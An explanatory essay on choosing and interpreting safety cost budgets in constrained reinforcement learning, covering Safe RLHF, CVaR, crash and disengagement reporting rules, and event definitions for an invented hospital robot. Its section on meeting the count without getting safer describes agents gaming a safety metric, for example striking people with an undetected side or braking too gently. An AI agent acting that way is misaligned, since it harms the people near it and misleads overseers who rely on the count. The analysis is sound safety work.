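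Classifying rules as hard or soft doesn't determine the hypothetical robot's budget either. A hard rule against contacts would keep the robot in its dock, and a soft one would set no limit. Someone still has to choose a number in between, which Lee and colleagues didn't ask anyone to do.

### Where researchers' budgets come from

Specialists, like the team that Roy and colleagues cite, often choose a budget by finding out what agents can achieve. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) call it standard practice to give harder tasks looser limits. They allow their simulated robot 20 collisions per episode when the task is to reach a goal, 35 when it is to push a box there, and 40 when it is to press the right button among moving obstacles.

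Li and colleagues also tried a limit of 20 for every task. An agent trained on the true costs then earned 1.81 points instead of 4.77 on the pushing task, and 2.62 instead of 8.96 on the button task. They describe this as a collapse to near zero, which is a bit strong because the agent kept 38% and 29% of its reward, but it clearly did much less of its job. For three running robots, the new limit was looser than the usual 5 steps above a set speed, and it led to about four times as much speeding for at most 7% more reward.

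This makes sense for comparing algorithms, because a limit that every agent meets, or that none can meet, doesn't distinguish them. But it is a backwards way to choose a safety requirement, because the robot is allowed twice as many collisions in the button task on the grounds that they are harder to avoid there. Weighing the harm against the difficulty of avoiding it might justify that, but Li and colleagues don't estimate the harm.

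Budgets also vary between papers. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the limit is "typically known" in advance and use 0, 35 or 40, depending on the task. They allow 40 units of cost in a goal-reaching task, while Li and colleagues allow 20 in their version. The versions may differ in difficulty, but neither team derives its figure from an estimate of harm.

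A hospital that copied these methods would train its robot without a limit, observe 0.03 contacts per trip, and perhaps choose a budget of 0.01 as a demanding but achievable reduction. It would not have considered whether 0.01 was safe enough for patients.

### Judging runs instead of naming a limit

People may find it easier to judge what a robot did than to state a limit beforehand. Chirra and colleagues have an evaluator watch all or part of a run and label it safe or unsafe. They prefer yes-or-no answers because earlier research found that people are less consistent when they give numbers. The algorithm learns a cost function from the labels, but somebody still has to supply the budget.

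Li and colleagues try to infer the budget as well. Their evaluator compares pairs of runs and labels each run safe or unsafe, and the algorithm works out a cost function and a limit that fit the answers. A standard version of this method failed on the goal-reaching task, where the agent appeared to satisfy the inferred limit but its true cost averaged 27, against a true limit of 20. Li and colleagues explain that the standard version underestimates the cost of the few runs in which one collision leads to many more. Their own version raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, and with it the agent's true cost averaged 18.5.

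Neither team used human evaluators for its robots. Software that knew the true costs gave the answers instead, and Li and colleagues allowed 20,000 answers per task. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need about 56 hours for each task.

Labels also fail for rare events, no matter how many labels the evaluator provides. If the manager of the invented hospital labeled individual trips, they would call a trip unsafe if it had a contact and safe otherwise, whether they would accept 0.01 contacts per trip or only 0.002. The labels would be identical, so no algorithm could recover the budget from them. To express a limit on something that rare, the manager has to think about hundreds of trips at once.

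### Reading very small numbers

People have trouble judging small probabilities without context. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told three groups that a chemical plant's chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and asked how risky the plant was. The groups' judgements hardly differed. People could tell such risks apart only with fairly rich context, such as descriptions of more familiar accidents at different points on the probability scale.

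The denominator also affects how risky a rate seems. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read 24.14 in 100. The second rate is nearly twice as high, but the first uses a larger number of deaths.

For the invented robot, a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip means one serious injury in 100,000 trips, and a budget of 0.002 means one in 500,000. Many people would probably treat both risks as negligible, although the first is five times the second. The difference is easier to see with a common denominator, as 10 serious injuries in a million trips against 2, or 10 contacts in a thousand trips against 2. If the porters the robot replaced made 20 contacts in a thousand trips, the manager could also compare the budgets with that familiar rate.

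No format is neutral, though. "Ten in a thousand" may well sound worse than "one in a hundred", and a company that wanted a looser budget could pick the milder-sounding one. The manager should see the budget in more than one format before agreeing to it.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have asked managers, patients or regulators to choose both cost budgets and penalty weights for the same system and compared how well they did with each. The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the same simulated robot to everyone and randomly assign each person to choose either a budget or a penalty weight. Participants would then see how many contacts, injuries and late medicines resulted over 10,000 trips by a robot trained with their number, and decide whether to change it.

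The main difficulty is scoring the answers fairly. If the experimenter measured how close the robot came to the number of contacts people wanted, the budget would score better almost automatically, because a budget states that number. A fairer measure would be whether people still accept the result after seeing the injuries and delays. The weight should also be stated in its most understandable form, such as dollars per serious injury avoided, rather than in arbitrary points. Half of each group should see beforehand what the robot can achieve, since the Málaga students' trouble with targets may have come largely from not knowing this.

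Regulators mostly interpret numbers that somebody else chose, so they need a different task. They could read a budget or a weight and pick the matching robot from several videos or incident logs, much as Rani and colleagues' participants did.

The groups would have to be far larger than in most existing studies. Muslimani and colleagues, for example, had groups of five and six people. If 60% of people accepted the result with one form and 40% with the other, the experimenter would need about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

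Everyone who chooses a budget should do so twice, in different units. At six trips an hour, 0.01 contacts per trip is the same as 0.06 contacts per hour. If a manager approves the first figure but rejects the second, the decision depends on the units, and the hospital still doesn't know how many contacts the manager would accept.

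## What a budget on expected cost promises, and what it does not

A manager who agrees to a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip may be accepting behavior they didn't imagine, because very different robots can meet that budget. One hypothetical robot bumps into one person on every hundredth trip. Another makes 9,999 trips without touching anyone, then hits people 100 times on a single trip, about once every six seconds. Both meet the budget because they average 0.01 contacts per trip.

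Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected cost treats rare, severe events as equal to frequent, mild ones. They show two paths with similar total costs near a forbidden zone. On one path the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, and on the other it never spends more than three in a row there. They think one long violation does more harm than a few short ones, so they also measure the longest run of unsafe steps.

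### What the average says about one trip

Let C be the number of contacts on a trip. C is never negative, and every trip with at least k contacts adds at least k to the total, so

E[C] ≥ k · P(C ≥ k)

If the expected cost is at most d, dividing by k gives Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k

For the invented robot, this means at most 1 trip in 100 has any contact, at most 1 in 1,000 has ten or more, and at most 1 in 10,000 has 100 or more. The budget alone guarantees nothing stronger, since the second robot meets it and makes 100 contacts on 1 trip in 10,000. To rule out such a trip, the hospital has to know more about the robot or add another limit.

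A small budget per trip also adds up. In 10,000 trips, or about ten weeks of running day and night, a robot that just meets the budget makes 100 contacts on average. The first robot would accumulate them steadily. If the second robot's bad trips happen at random, it has a 37% chance of finishing all its trips with no contacts.

### Why the best policy may mix safe and unsafe trips

Because the budget limits only the average, an agent can use safe trips to offset unsafe ones. The invented robot takes the quick route through the waiting area on two trips in seven, because the budget allows no more. On those trips it averages 0.03 contacts per trip, three times the budget, and about 86% of all its contacts happen in the waiting area.

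A single limit can introduce randomness, but it doesn't make the whole policy random. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), there is an optimal policy that chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions. The invented robot makes that choice at the start of the trip, when it picks its route.

Random choices are unwelcome in a machine that people have to trust. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A hospital could insist on a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action after the same events. The hypothetical robot would then have to use the back corridor every time and would lose 0.04 points per trip.

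Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, but McMahan shows how to find a near-optimal one efficiently. The difficulty partly disappears for machines with continuous states and actions, such as steering angles. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that deterministic policies are sufficient in this setting.

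But even a deterministic policy can meet the budget on average and still go ahead when an observation has raised its expected cost above the budget. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that can explore either of two tunnels, with a cost of 10 if rocks damage its wheels and a budget of 5. Tunnel A earns more but has an even chance of being rocky. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then reports on the terrain. If it reports rocks, the expected cost of going on is 8, and if it reports none, the expected cost is 2. The average is 5, which meets the budget, so the optimal policy enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, the rover therefore goes ahead with an expected cost above its budget, even though it could take the other tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

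### Averaging over people and prompts

An average over trips can also hide a group of people who bear most of the risk. If a share q of trips goes to one ward and all other trips are free of contacts, a budget of d allows an average of d/q contacts per trip to that ward. Suppose 1 trip in 20 goes to a ward for frail elderly patients. The hypothetical robot could average 0.2 contacts per trip there, or one every five trips, and still meet its budget of 0.01. Those patients would face 20 times the advertised rate, and a contact would probably hurt them more.

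The hospital could require the robot to meet the budget on each ward separately. That takes more data, because only one in 20 of the robot's trips goes to this ward. As with the wheelchair fault, it also helps only the groups that somebody thought to list.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in language models, where the average is over prompts. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model that scores how harmful each answer is, and limits the expected score. Harmful answers score above 0 and safe ones 0 or below.

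Because these scores can be negative, Markov's inequality no longer applies, and a very safe answer can cancel out a harmful one. The average is therefore even less informative than it is for the robot. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that score −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 is within a limit of 0, but the second answer is still harmful.

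Peng and colleagues found the same thing in trained models. After Safe RLHF, the cost model gave Alpaca-7B's answers an average score of −12.5 but classified 9.4% of them as harmful. For Llama 3.2-3B, the average was −6.9, and 23% of answers were classified as harmful. Their own method counts every negative score as zero, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones. It reduced the harmful share to 3.9% for Alpaca and 8.5% for Llama. It also made the models slightly more helpful than they were before safety training, whereas Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

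GPT-4's ratings of answers to a different mix of prompts were much less favorable. It rated about 70% of the new method's answers safe, compared with about half for Safe RLHF. Both models are small and old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the cancelling results from averaging, so it could affect any model whose developer limits only the average of such scores.

Researchers chose to limit the average cost largely because that is easier to train for. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping every possible response below the limit is hard with neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to keep even its average cost within the limit.

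### Limits that promise something else

A hospital can ask for more than a good average. The table shows four other kinds of limit, with invented figures for the delivery robot.

| Kind of limit | Formula | What the hospital could truthfully tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 0.01 | Contacts average at most 1 per 100 trips. |
| Chance constraint | P(C ≥ 2) ≤ 0.00001 | At most 1 trip in 100,000 has more than one contact. |
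| Conditional value at risk | CVaR₀.₀₀₀₁(C) ≤ 2 | The worst 1 in 10,000 trips average at most two contacts. |
| Every episode | C ≤ 1 on every trip | No trip has more than one contact. |
| Every state | W(h) + V(h) ≤ 0.01 after every history h | The robot never continues with a plan that carries more than 0.01 expected contacts for the trip. |

All of these statements apply only to conditions like those in which the hospital checked them.

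#### Chance constraints

A chance constraint on having any contact at all would add nothing to the budget here, because by Markov's inequality a robot within budget has contacts on at most 1% of trips. Used alone, that constraint would be much weaker than the budget, because it would permit 100 contacts on every hundredth trip, an average of one per trip. The constraint in the table is more useful because it limits how often a trip has several contacts. The budget alone would allow two or more contacts on 1 trip in 200.

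In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) train for such constraints by showing the agent its running total of cost and penalising it only when the total passes the cap. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the agent satisfy a chance constraint, although it may be more cautious than it needs to be. Finding the best policy is much harder, and McMahan notes that, in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation under chance constraints.

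Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, also make the designer state how much confidence the test results must provide. In their method, 298 consecutive contact-free trips would give 95% confidence that at least 99% of trips are contact-free, assuming every contact rate was equally plausible beforehand. Reaching the same confidence for the 1-in-100,000 limit would take about 300,000 trips without a bad one, or nearly six years of continuous running.

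#### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the average cost over a stated worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost at position u when all episodes are ranked from the lowest cost to the highest.

The choice of α matters a great deal for rare events. With α at 10%, the two robots at the start of this section have the same CVaR, 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, because all their contacts fall within the worst tenth of trips. With α at 1%, both still have the same CVaR, now 1. With α at 1 in 10,000, the first robot's CVaR is still 1 and the second's is 100. But to average over ten trips in that worst 1 in 10,000, a hospital would have to record 100,000 trips, which would take one robot about two years.

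The hospital could instead apply the old budget of 0.01 contacts per trip to the worst tenth of trips. This would be ten times stricter, allowing an average of only 0.001 contacts per trip across all trips. The robot would have to use the back corridor at half speed, and its reward would fall from 0.90 points to 0.66. The limit would still allow one trip in 100,000 to have 100 contacts.

A regulator should also ask for the formula, because researchers use the term "CVaR" inconsistently. Jiang and colleagues use "CVaR constraint" to mean a limit on the expected excess over the cap. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), α is the share of episodes left out of the average, so a CVaR "at 0.9" describes the worst tenth of episodes.

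#### A limit on every episode

A limit of zero contacts on every trip would keep the hypothetical robot in its dock. A limit of one would disrupt surprisingly few trips, because the robot can stop after its first contact and wait for a member of staff. It would abandon at most 1 trip in 100, and it could not make 100 contacts on one trip as long as it detected the first. The average number of contacts per trip would then equal the probability that a trip has a contact, which is much easier to explain.

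Limits on every episode work best for quantities the agent can track. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. But a limit of one contact per trip doesn't restrict how many trips have a contact, so the hospital would still need the budget on expected cost.

#### A limit at every state

The simplest version limits what may happen at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention cars that must always keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and safety filters that block any command that would break such a rule. The delivery robot's rule could be never to exceed walking pace within a metre of a person. The regulator could then be sure about the robot's speed near people, but not about its contact with them.

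Ho and colleagues' version, in the table, limits expected cost throughout the episode. W(h) is the expected cost of the steps already taken, given what the agent knew when it took each one, and V(h) is the expected cost still to come. The rover would have to avoid tunnel A after a report of rocks, because the expected cost of 8 is over the limit of 5. The delivery robot could never use the waiting area, because choosing that route already brings the expected total to 0.03. Ho and colleagues prove that this kind of limit never requires random choices, as long as some policy can meet it.

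That may be a lot to assume. If a visitor steps out in front of the robot and the robot has a 5% chance of hitting them whatever it does, no policy meets a limit of 0.01 at that moment.

### Whether training can control the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested how bad the worst episodes get when training limits only the average cost. They ran trained agents for 100 episodes each, with a budget of 25, and averaged the cost of the ten worst. On a task where a simulated robot travels to goals, agents trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Across three navigation tasks and five methods, the average cost of the worst tenth was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average, so the CPO result shows more clearly that an agent can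 meet its budget on average and still have episodes that far exceed it.

Stricter training did not help in these cluttered environments. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including a CVaR penalty and an agent that observed its remaining budget. As they penalised cost more heavily on the goal task, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of costs stayed above about 130.

The results were much better for running robots with a speed limit. On one such task, a method with a CVaR penalty had no violations and scored 2,868 points. The ordinary Lagrangian method scored 3,255, but its worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 597. On another speed-limit task, the CVaR method was safer and scored more than twice as many points.

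It isn't clear that using CVaR kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget, because a version of the method that penalised only average cost did the same on both tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the worst episodes only where the agent can reliably be safe and successful at once. If they are right, a hospital should check whether its building has something like the back corridor before choosing a formula. Their evidence is limited, though, because each figure for the tail comes from ten episodes per trained agent, and most results come from three training runs.

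*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares Safe RLHF with a method that can give most weight to the worst answers. On the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-3B, the share of safe answers rose from 93% to 97% with a CVaR weighting. The worst answers were less harmful, but the average cost was slightly higher and the model was somewhat less helpful.

However, Chittepu and colleagues measured those percentages with the same cost model they had used in training. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the CVaR model's answer better in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's better in 25%, with the rest tied. This four-point difference is well within the variation between training runs.

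### Helping people read the budget correctly

A regulator who gets the right kind of limit still has to explain it, and people often misread probabilities because nobody tells them what the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it will rain on 3 in 10 days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, where the most popular answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time. A few people thought that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain.

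The American public may not do as well as the New York figure suggests. The journalist Begley describes a later study of 450 college students by Susan Joslyn and colleagues at the University of Washington. Joslyn concluded that only about half the population understands what a 20% chance of rain means.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have them. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

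A hospital visitor could similarly take 0.01 contacts per trip to mean that the robot hits 1% of the people it passes, or that no single trip can exceed the limit. The surveys were about rain forecasts, so they don't show how many visitors would make these mistakes. Familiarity with the figure probably won't help much. In the five cities, people who had spent more of their lives with probabilistic forecasts were only slightly more likely to understand them.

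A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, though the name sounds like it comes once a century. A house exposed to that risk for 30 years has about a 26% chance of at least one such flood. Similarly, if each trip independently has a 1% chance of a contact, 100 trips have a 37% chance of passing without one and a 26% chance of including two or more, so "one contact per 100 trips" doesn't mean that 99 safe trips follow each contact.

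Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend saying exactly which events a percentage refers to and ruling out the likely misreadings. If the invented hospital also made its robot stop after a contact and applied the budget to each route and ward, its public notice could read:

> On average, the robot may touch a person on no more than 1 in 100 delivery trips. The limit applies to trips, not to the people the robot passes or the time it spends moving. Because it is an average, two contacts can happen close together. If the robot only just meets the limit, we would expect about 100 contacts in 10,000 trips, which is about ten weeks of continuous running. We estimate that 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The robot stops after its first contact on any trip, and it must meet the same limit on each route and each ward separately.

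## What counts as a safety event

Visitors can understand the hospital's notice only if the hospital has defined what counts as touching a person. It must decide whether a brush against a coat is a contact, whether pushing a visitor along a wall for ten seconds is one contact or ten, and whether the robot did anything wrong if the visitor jumped clear. Each decision changes how much harm a budget of 0.01 allows.

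### One log, three scores

Suppose the invented robot acts once a second and makes ten contacts in 1,000 trips. Nine last one second each. In the tenth, the robot pins a visitor against a wall for 11 seconds. As before, 1 contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury on average.

| What counts as one event | Score per trip for the invented log | What a budget of 0.01 would allow in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
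| A second of contact | 0.02 | 5 contacts, if they average two seconds |
| A contact | 0.01 | 10 contacts |
| A serious injury | 0.00001 (expected) | 10,000 contacts and 10 serious injuries |

A manager who approved "0.01 events per trip" without asking what counts as an event could end up with a robot that hits ten people on every trip.

Ray and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe time step, so their budget of 25 allows either one 25-step collision or 25 one-step touches. The cost is still 1 if the robot hits two vases at once. Some of their easier test environments contain a vase or a pillar that the robot can hit at no cost, so a robot could hit it in every episode and still have a total cost of zero.

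Another practical drawback of counting steps is that the score depends on how often the robot acts. If the hospital robot acted ten times a second, the same ten contacts would score about 0.2 per trip instead of 0.02. Eckel and colleagues' proposed measure mostly avoids this because it divides the longest run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. The 11-second contact scores 11/600, or about 0.018, at either rate.

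The choice also affects what the robot learns. Counting each contact once, however long it lasts, gives the robot no reason to back away from someone it has already hit. Counting each second of contact gives it a reason, but a hard blow then counts the same as a brush of the same length. Counting injuries is closer to what the hospital cares about, but with one serious injury in 100,000 trips, the robot would have almost nothing to learn from, and the hospital would miss any injury that a visitor didn't report.

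### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California collected data on an event that companies could interpret in different ways. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report their disengagements and test miles every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. The annual report that the California DMV announced in *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026) covered more than 9 million test miles.

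It was hard to decide when safety required a takeover. A test driver who takes the wheel before a busy junction usually can't know what the car would have done. Suppose two companies' cars drive identically for 10,000 miles each, and the test drivers at each company take over 20 times. The first company reports all 20 takeovers, or one per 500 miles. The second decides that 18 were merely precautionary and reports two, or one per 5,000 miles, so its cars look ten times better.

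Even the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), described the rule as broader than its text. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The companies also tested on different roads, and a driver has fewer reasons to intervene on quiet suburban streets than in the middle of San Francisco.

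A company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer is particularly bad, because a prompt takeover may be all that stops a test car from hitting someone.

The department dropped disengagement reports because it thought they gave no meaningful insight into safety. New rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what each kind of permit holder must now report:

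| Permit | Events | Main schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Collisions, braking events, system failures | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Collisions, braking events, immobilisations | Monthly |
| Deployment (service to the public) | Collisions, plus immobilisations or system failures, depending on the level of automation | Quarterly, but monthly for collisions |

All of them must report their mileage, and some collisions also require a report within five days. The monthly reports began in August, and the quarterly ones were first due by the end of September. An immobilisation is when a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene.

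A system failure counts only if a driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation has stopped the system from driving reliably. Companies asked for this definition, which spares them from reporting routine takeovers but may also exclude some informative ones. If a driver takes the wheel because the car hasn't recognised a wheelchair user, the company could argue that the software worked as designed and therefore didn't malfunction.

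A braking report might reveal that kind of fault, and California requires these reports regularly during testing. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company applying to serve the public to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months and a safety case. Once its cars are carrying passengers under a deployment permit, the regular reports no longer include braking.

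### Which crashes the federal government counts

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes instead of takeovers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. A company named in the order must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and

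- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, wheelchair user or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag inflated; or
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system.

Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage count only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or hit something, so a small dent that another driver puts in a self-driving car no longer counts.

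Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it wanted to focus on the reports that had been most useful in its safety reviews, and it estimates that the changes cut companies' paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. The saving may be sensible, but a drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could come partly from the new definition. The current order runs until April 2028.

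Anyone who wants to put a budget on crashes has to choose an outcome, and each option has a different weakness.

| Outcome | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Common enough to measure quickly | Most contacts do little harm, and not every vehicle records them |
| Any reported injury | Closer to what people care about | Depends on whether the injured person tells anyone |
| Airbag deployment | The vehicle can record it automatically | Hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set one off |
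| Serious injury | Captures the harm that matters most | Rare, and may need medical follow-up to confirm |

The federal order combines several outcomes, partly because it is meant to find defects, and it is much less useful for checking a budget. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A company whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

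Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from such redacted records.

Minor crashes can expose a serious fault. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving car developer, after 16 crashes in Texas, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. One crash caused a minor injury that didn't need hospital treatment, but the cars were changing lanes into other vehicles' paths and failing to stop for slow or stationary ones. Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because the software could change lanes without giving way. None of the crashes would have counted against a budget on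 serious injuries, and even a budget on all crashes might have appeared to be met while the rate was falling.

Some dangerous behaviour causes no crash. Waymo's robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a November 2026 federal inquiry into whether the fix worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix across its fleet. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so a crash count would not have included this behaviour. Most parents would want someone to act before a collision happened.

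### Measuring near misses

Engineers often count near misses as well as collisions. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. If the invented robot travels at 1.5 metres per second towards a visitor who is 3 metres away and walking towards it at 1 metre per second, then

time to collision = 3 / (1.5 + 1.0) = 1.2 seconds

When two paths cross, post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the shared spot and the other arriving there. If the visitor leaves the spot where their paths cross and the robot reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

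The hospital would still have to choose a threshold. The first encounter counts as a near miss if the limit on time to collision is 1.5 seconds, but not if it is 1 second. Neither measure captures how bad a collision would have been. A robot moving at 0.1 metres per second towards a stationary visitor 12 centimetres away also has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. If a visitor jumps backwards instead of crossing the robot's path, there is no post-encroachment time to record, though the visitor probably had a worse fright.

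There is fairly encouraging evidence that near misses predict minor crashes. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used recordings from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The drivers had 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. Crashes and near-crashes tended to rise and fall together. Including near-crashes made risk estimates more precise, but it tended to understate how much a given factor raised the risk of a crash.

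Most of those crashes were minor, so the study can't show that near misses predict deaths. It also identified near-crashes by sudden evasive manoeuvres, which trained analysts checked on video, so it didn't test a simple threshold on time to collision. The drivers were also human, and people usually brake or swerve when they notice danger. A robot that fails to recognise a wheelchair doesn't brake before hitting it. If the hospital measured near misses by hard braking, this fault would cause contacts with no near misses recorded beforehand.

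### Common events and severe ones

At its budgeted rate, the hypothetical robot makes about 100 contacts in ten weeks, and the expected number of serious injuries in that time is 0.1. The hospital can therefore learn how often contacts happen within weeks, but it would need years to learn how often serious injuries do.

Relying on contacts is risky because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an update halves the contacts to 0.005 per trip, mostly by preventing gentle brushes in doorways. The robot also moves faster, so 1 in 400 of the remaining contacts causes a serious injury, compared with 1 in 1,000 before. The rate of serious injuries is then

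0.005 / 400 = 0.0000125 per trip

or one in 80,000 trips, up from one in 100,000. After ten weeks the log would show about 50 contacts instead of 100, and the manager would probably congratulate the engineer.

Recording the robot's speed at each contact would help, because the speed is known immediately and is clearly linked to injury. If contacts became rarer but faster, the manager could ask for an explanation before someone got hurt. The hospital should still investigate every serious injury, because even one may show that the assumed link between contacts and injuries is wrong.

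### Meeting the count without getting safer

Reinforcement learning makes a poorly chosen safety event more dangerous, because the agent will learn any behaviour that lowers the number of recorded events and keeps the reward high. If only the front bumper detects contact, the robot may learn to squeeze past people and hit them with its side. If the event is any contact, the robot may learn to drive straight at visitors, since most will get out of the way and the delivery will be faster. If hard braking counts as an event, it may learn to brake too gently or too late.

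A company can do something similar without changing the software. Suppose the robot averages 0.014 contacts per round trip, which is over budget. If the company counts the outward and return journeys as separate trips, the average falls to 0.007, which is within budget.

The federal order closes some loopholes of this kind. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't avoid a report by having the system hand control back to the driver just before impact. A crash also counts if the automated vehicle allegedly contributed to it without touching anything, such as by braking suddenly and causing two other cars to collide. The company's duty to report starts when it hears of an allegation, even from the news, whether or not it has confirmed it. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

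A hospital would need to settle its definitions before testing starts, including the unit of exposure, the sensors that detect a contact, and the gap that separates one contact from the next. If it has to change a definition later, it should score the earlier trips under both versions so that nobody mistakes the change for an improvement.

Severity classes also help if each has its own limit. The hospital might separate brushes, contacts that cause pain or knock someone off balance, and injuries that need treatment. A single weighted total would bring back the cancelling problem, because if a brush scored 1 and an injury 100, the robot could offset an extra injury by avoiding 100 brushes.

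Someone outside the company should classify each event, ideally from the original video and without knowing how close the robot is to its limit. Two people should classify a sample separately. If one finds seven contacts in 1,000 trips and the other finds 13, the hospital can't yet say whether the robot met a budget of ten.

Since July 2026, a California police officer who sees a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. Officers will see only a small part of the cars' driving, so the notices won't give a reliable rate of violations, but the company can't remove them by redefining a disengagement. The hospital could get a similar outside check by letting nurses and porters report anything the robot did that worried them, and keeping those reports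 out of the robot's training.

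## Turning engineering risk targets into episode budgets

Once the hospital has defined a contact, it can compare its budget with the numerical safety targets that engineers use for factory machines, cars and aircraft. Those targets also cap a rate, but they count failures or deaths instead of contacts, they usually apply per hour instead of per trip, and most of them cover only one part of a machine.

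### What each target counts

IEC 61508 grades safety functions, each of which is one specific protective job, by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. In an example from a basic IEC guide (2004), a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the machine must cut power to the motor and stop the blade within one second. The SIL covers everything this job depends on, including the switch, wiring, motor and brake.

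The standard has two scales, as Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, sets out:

| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
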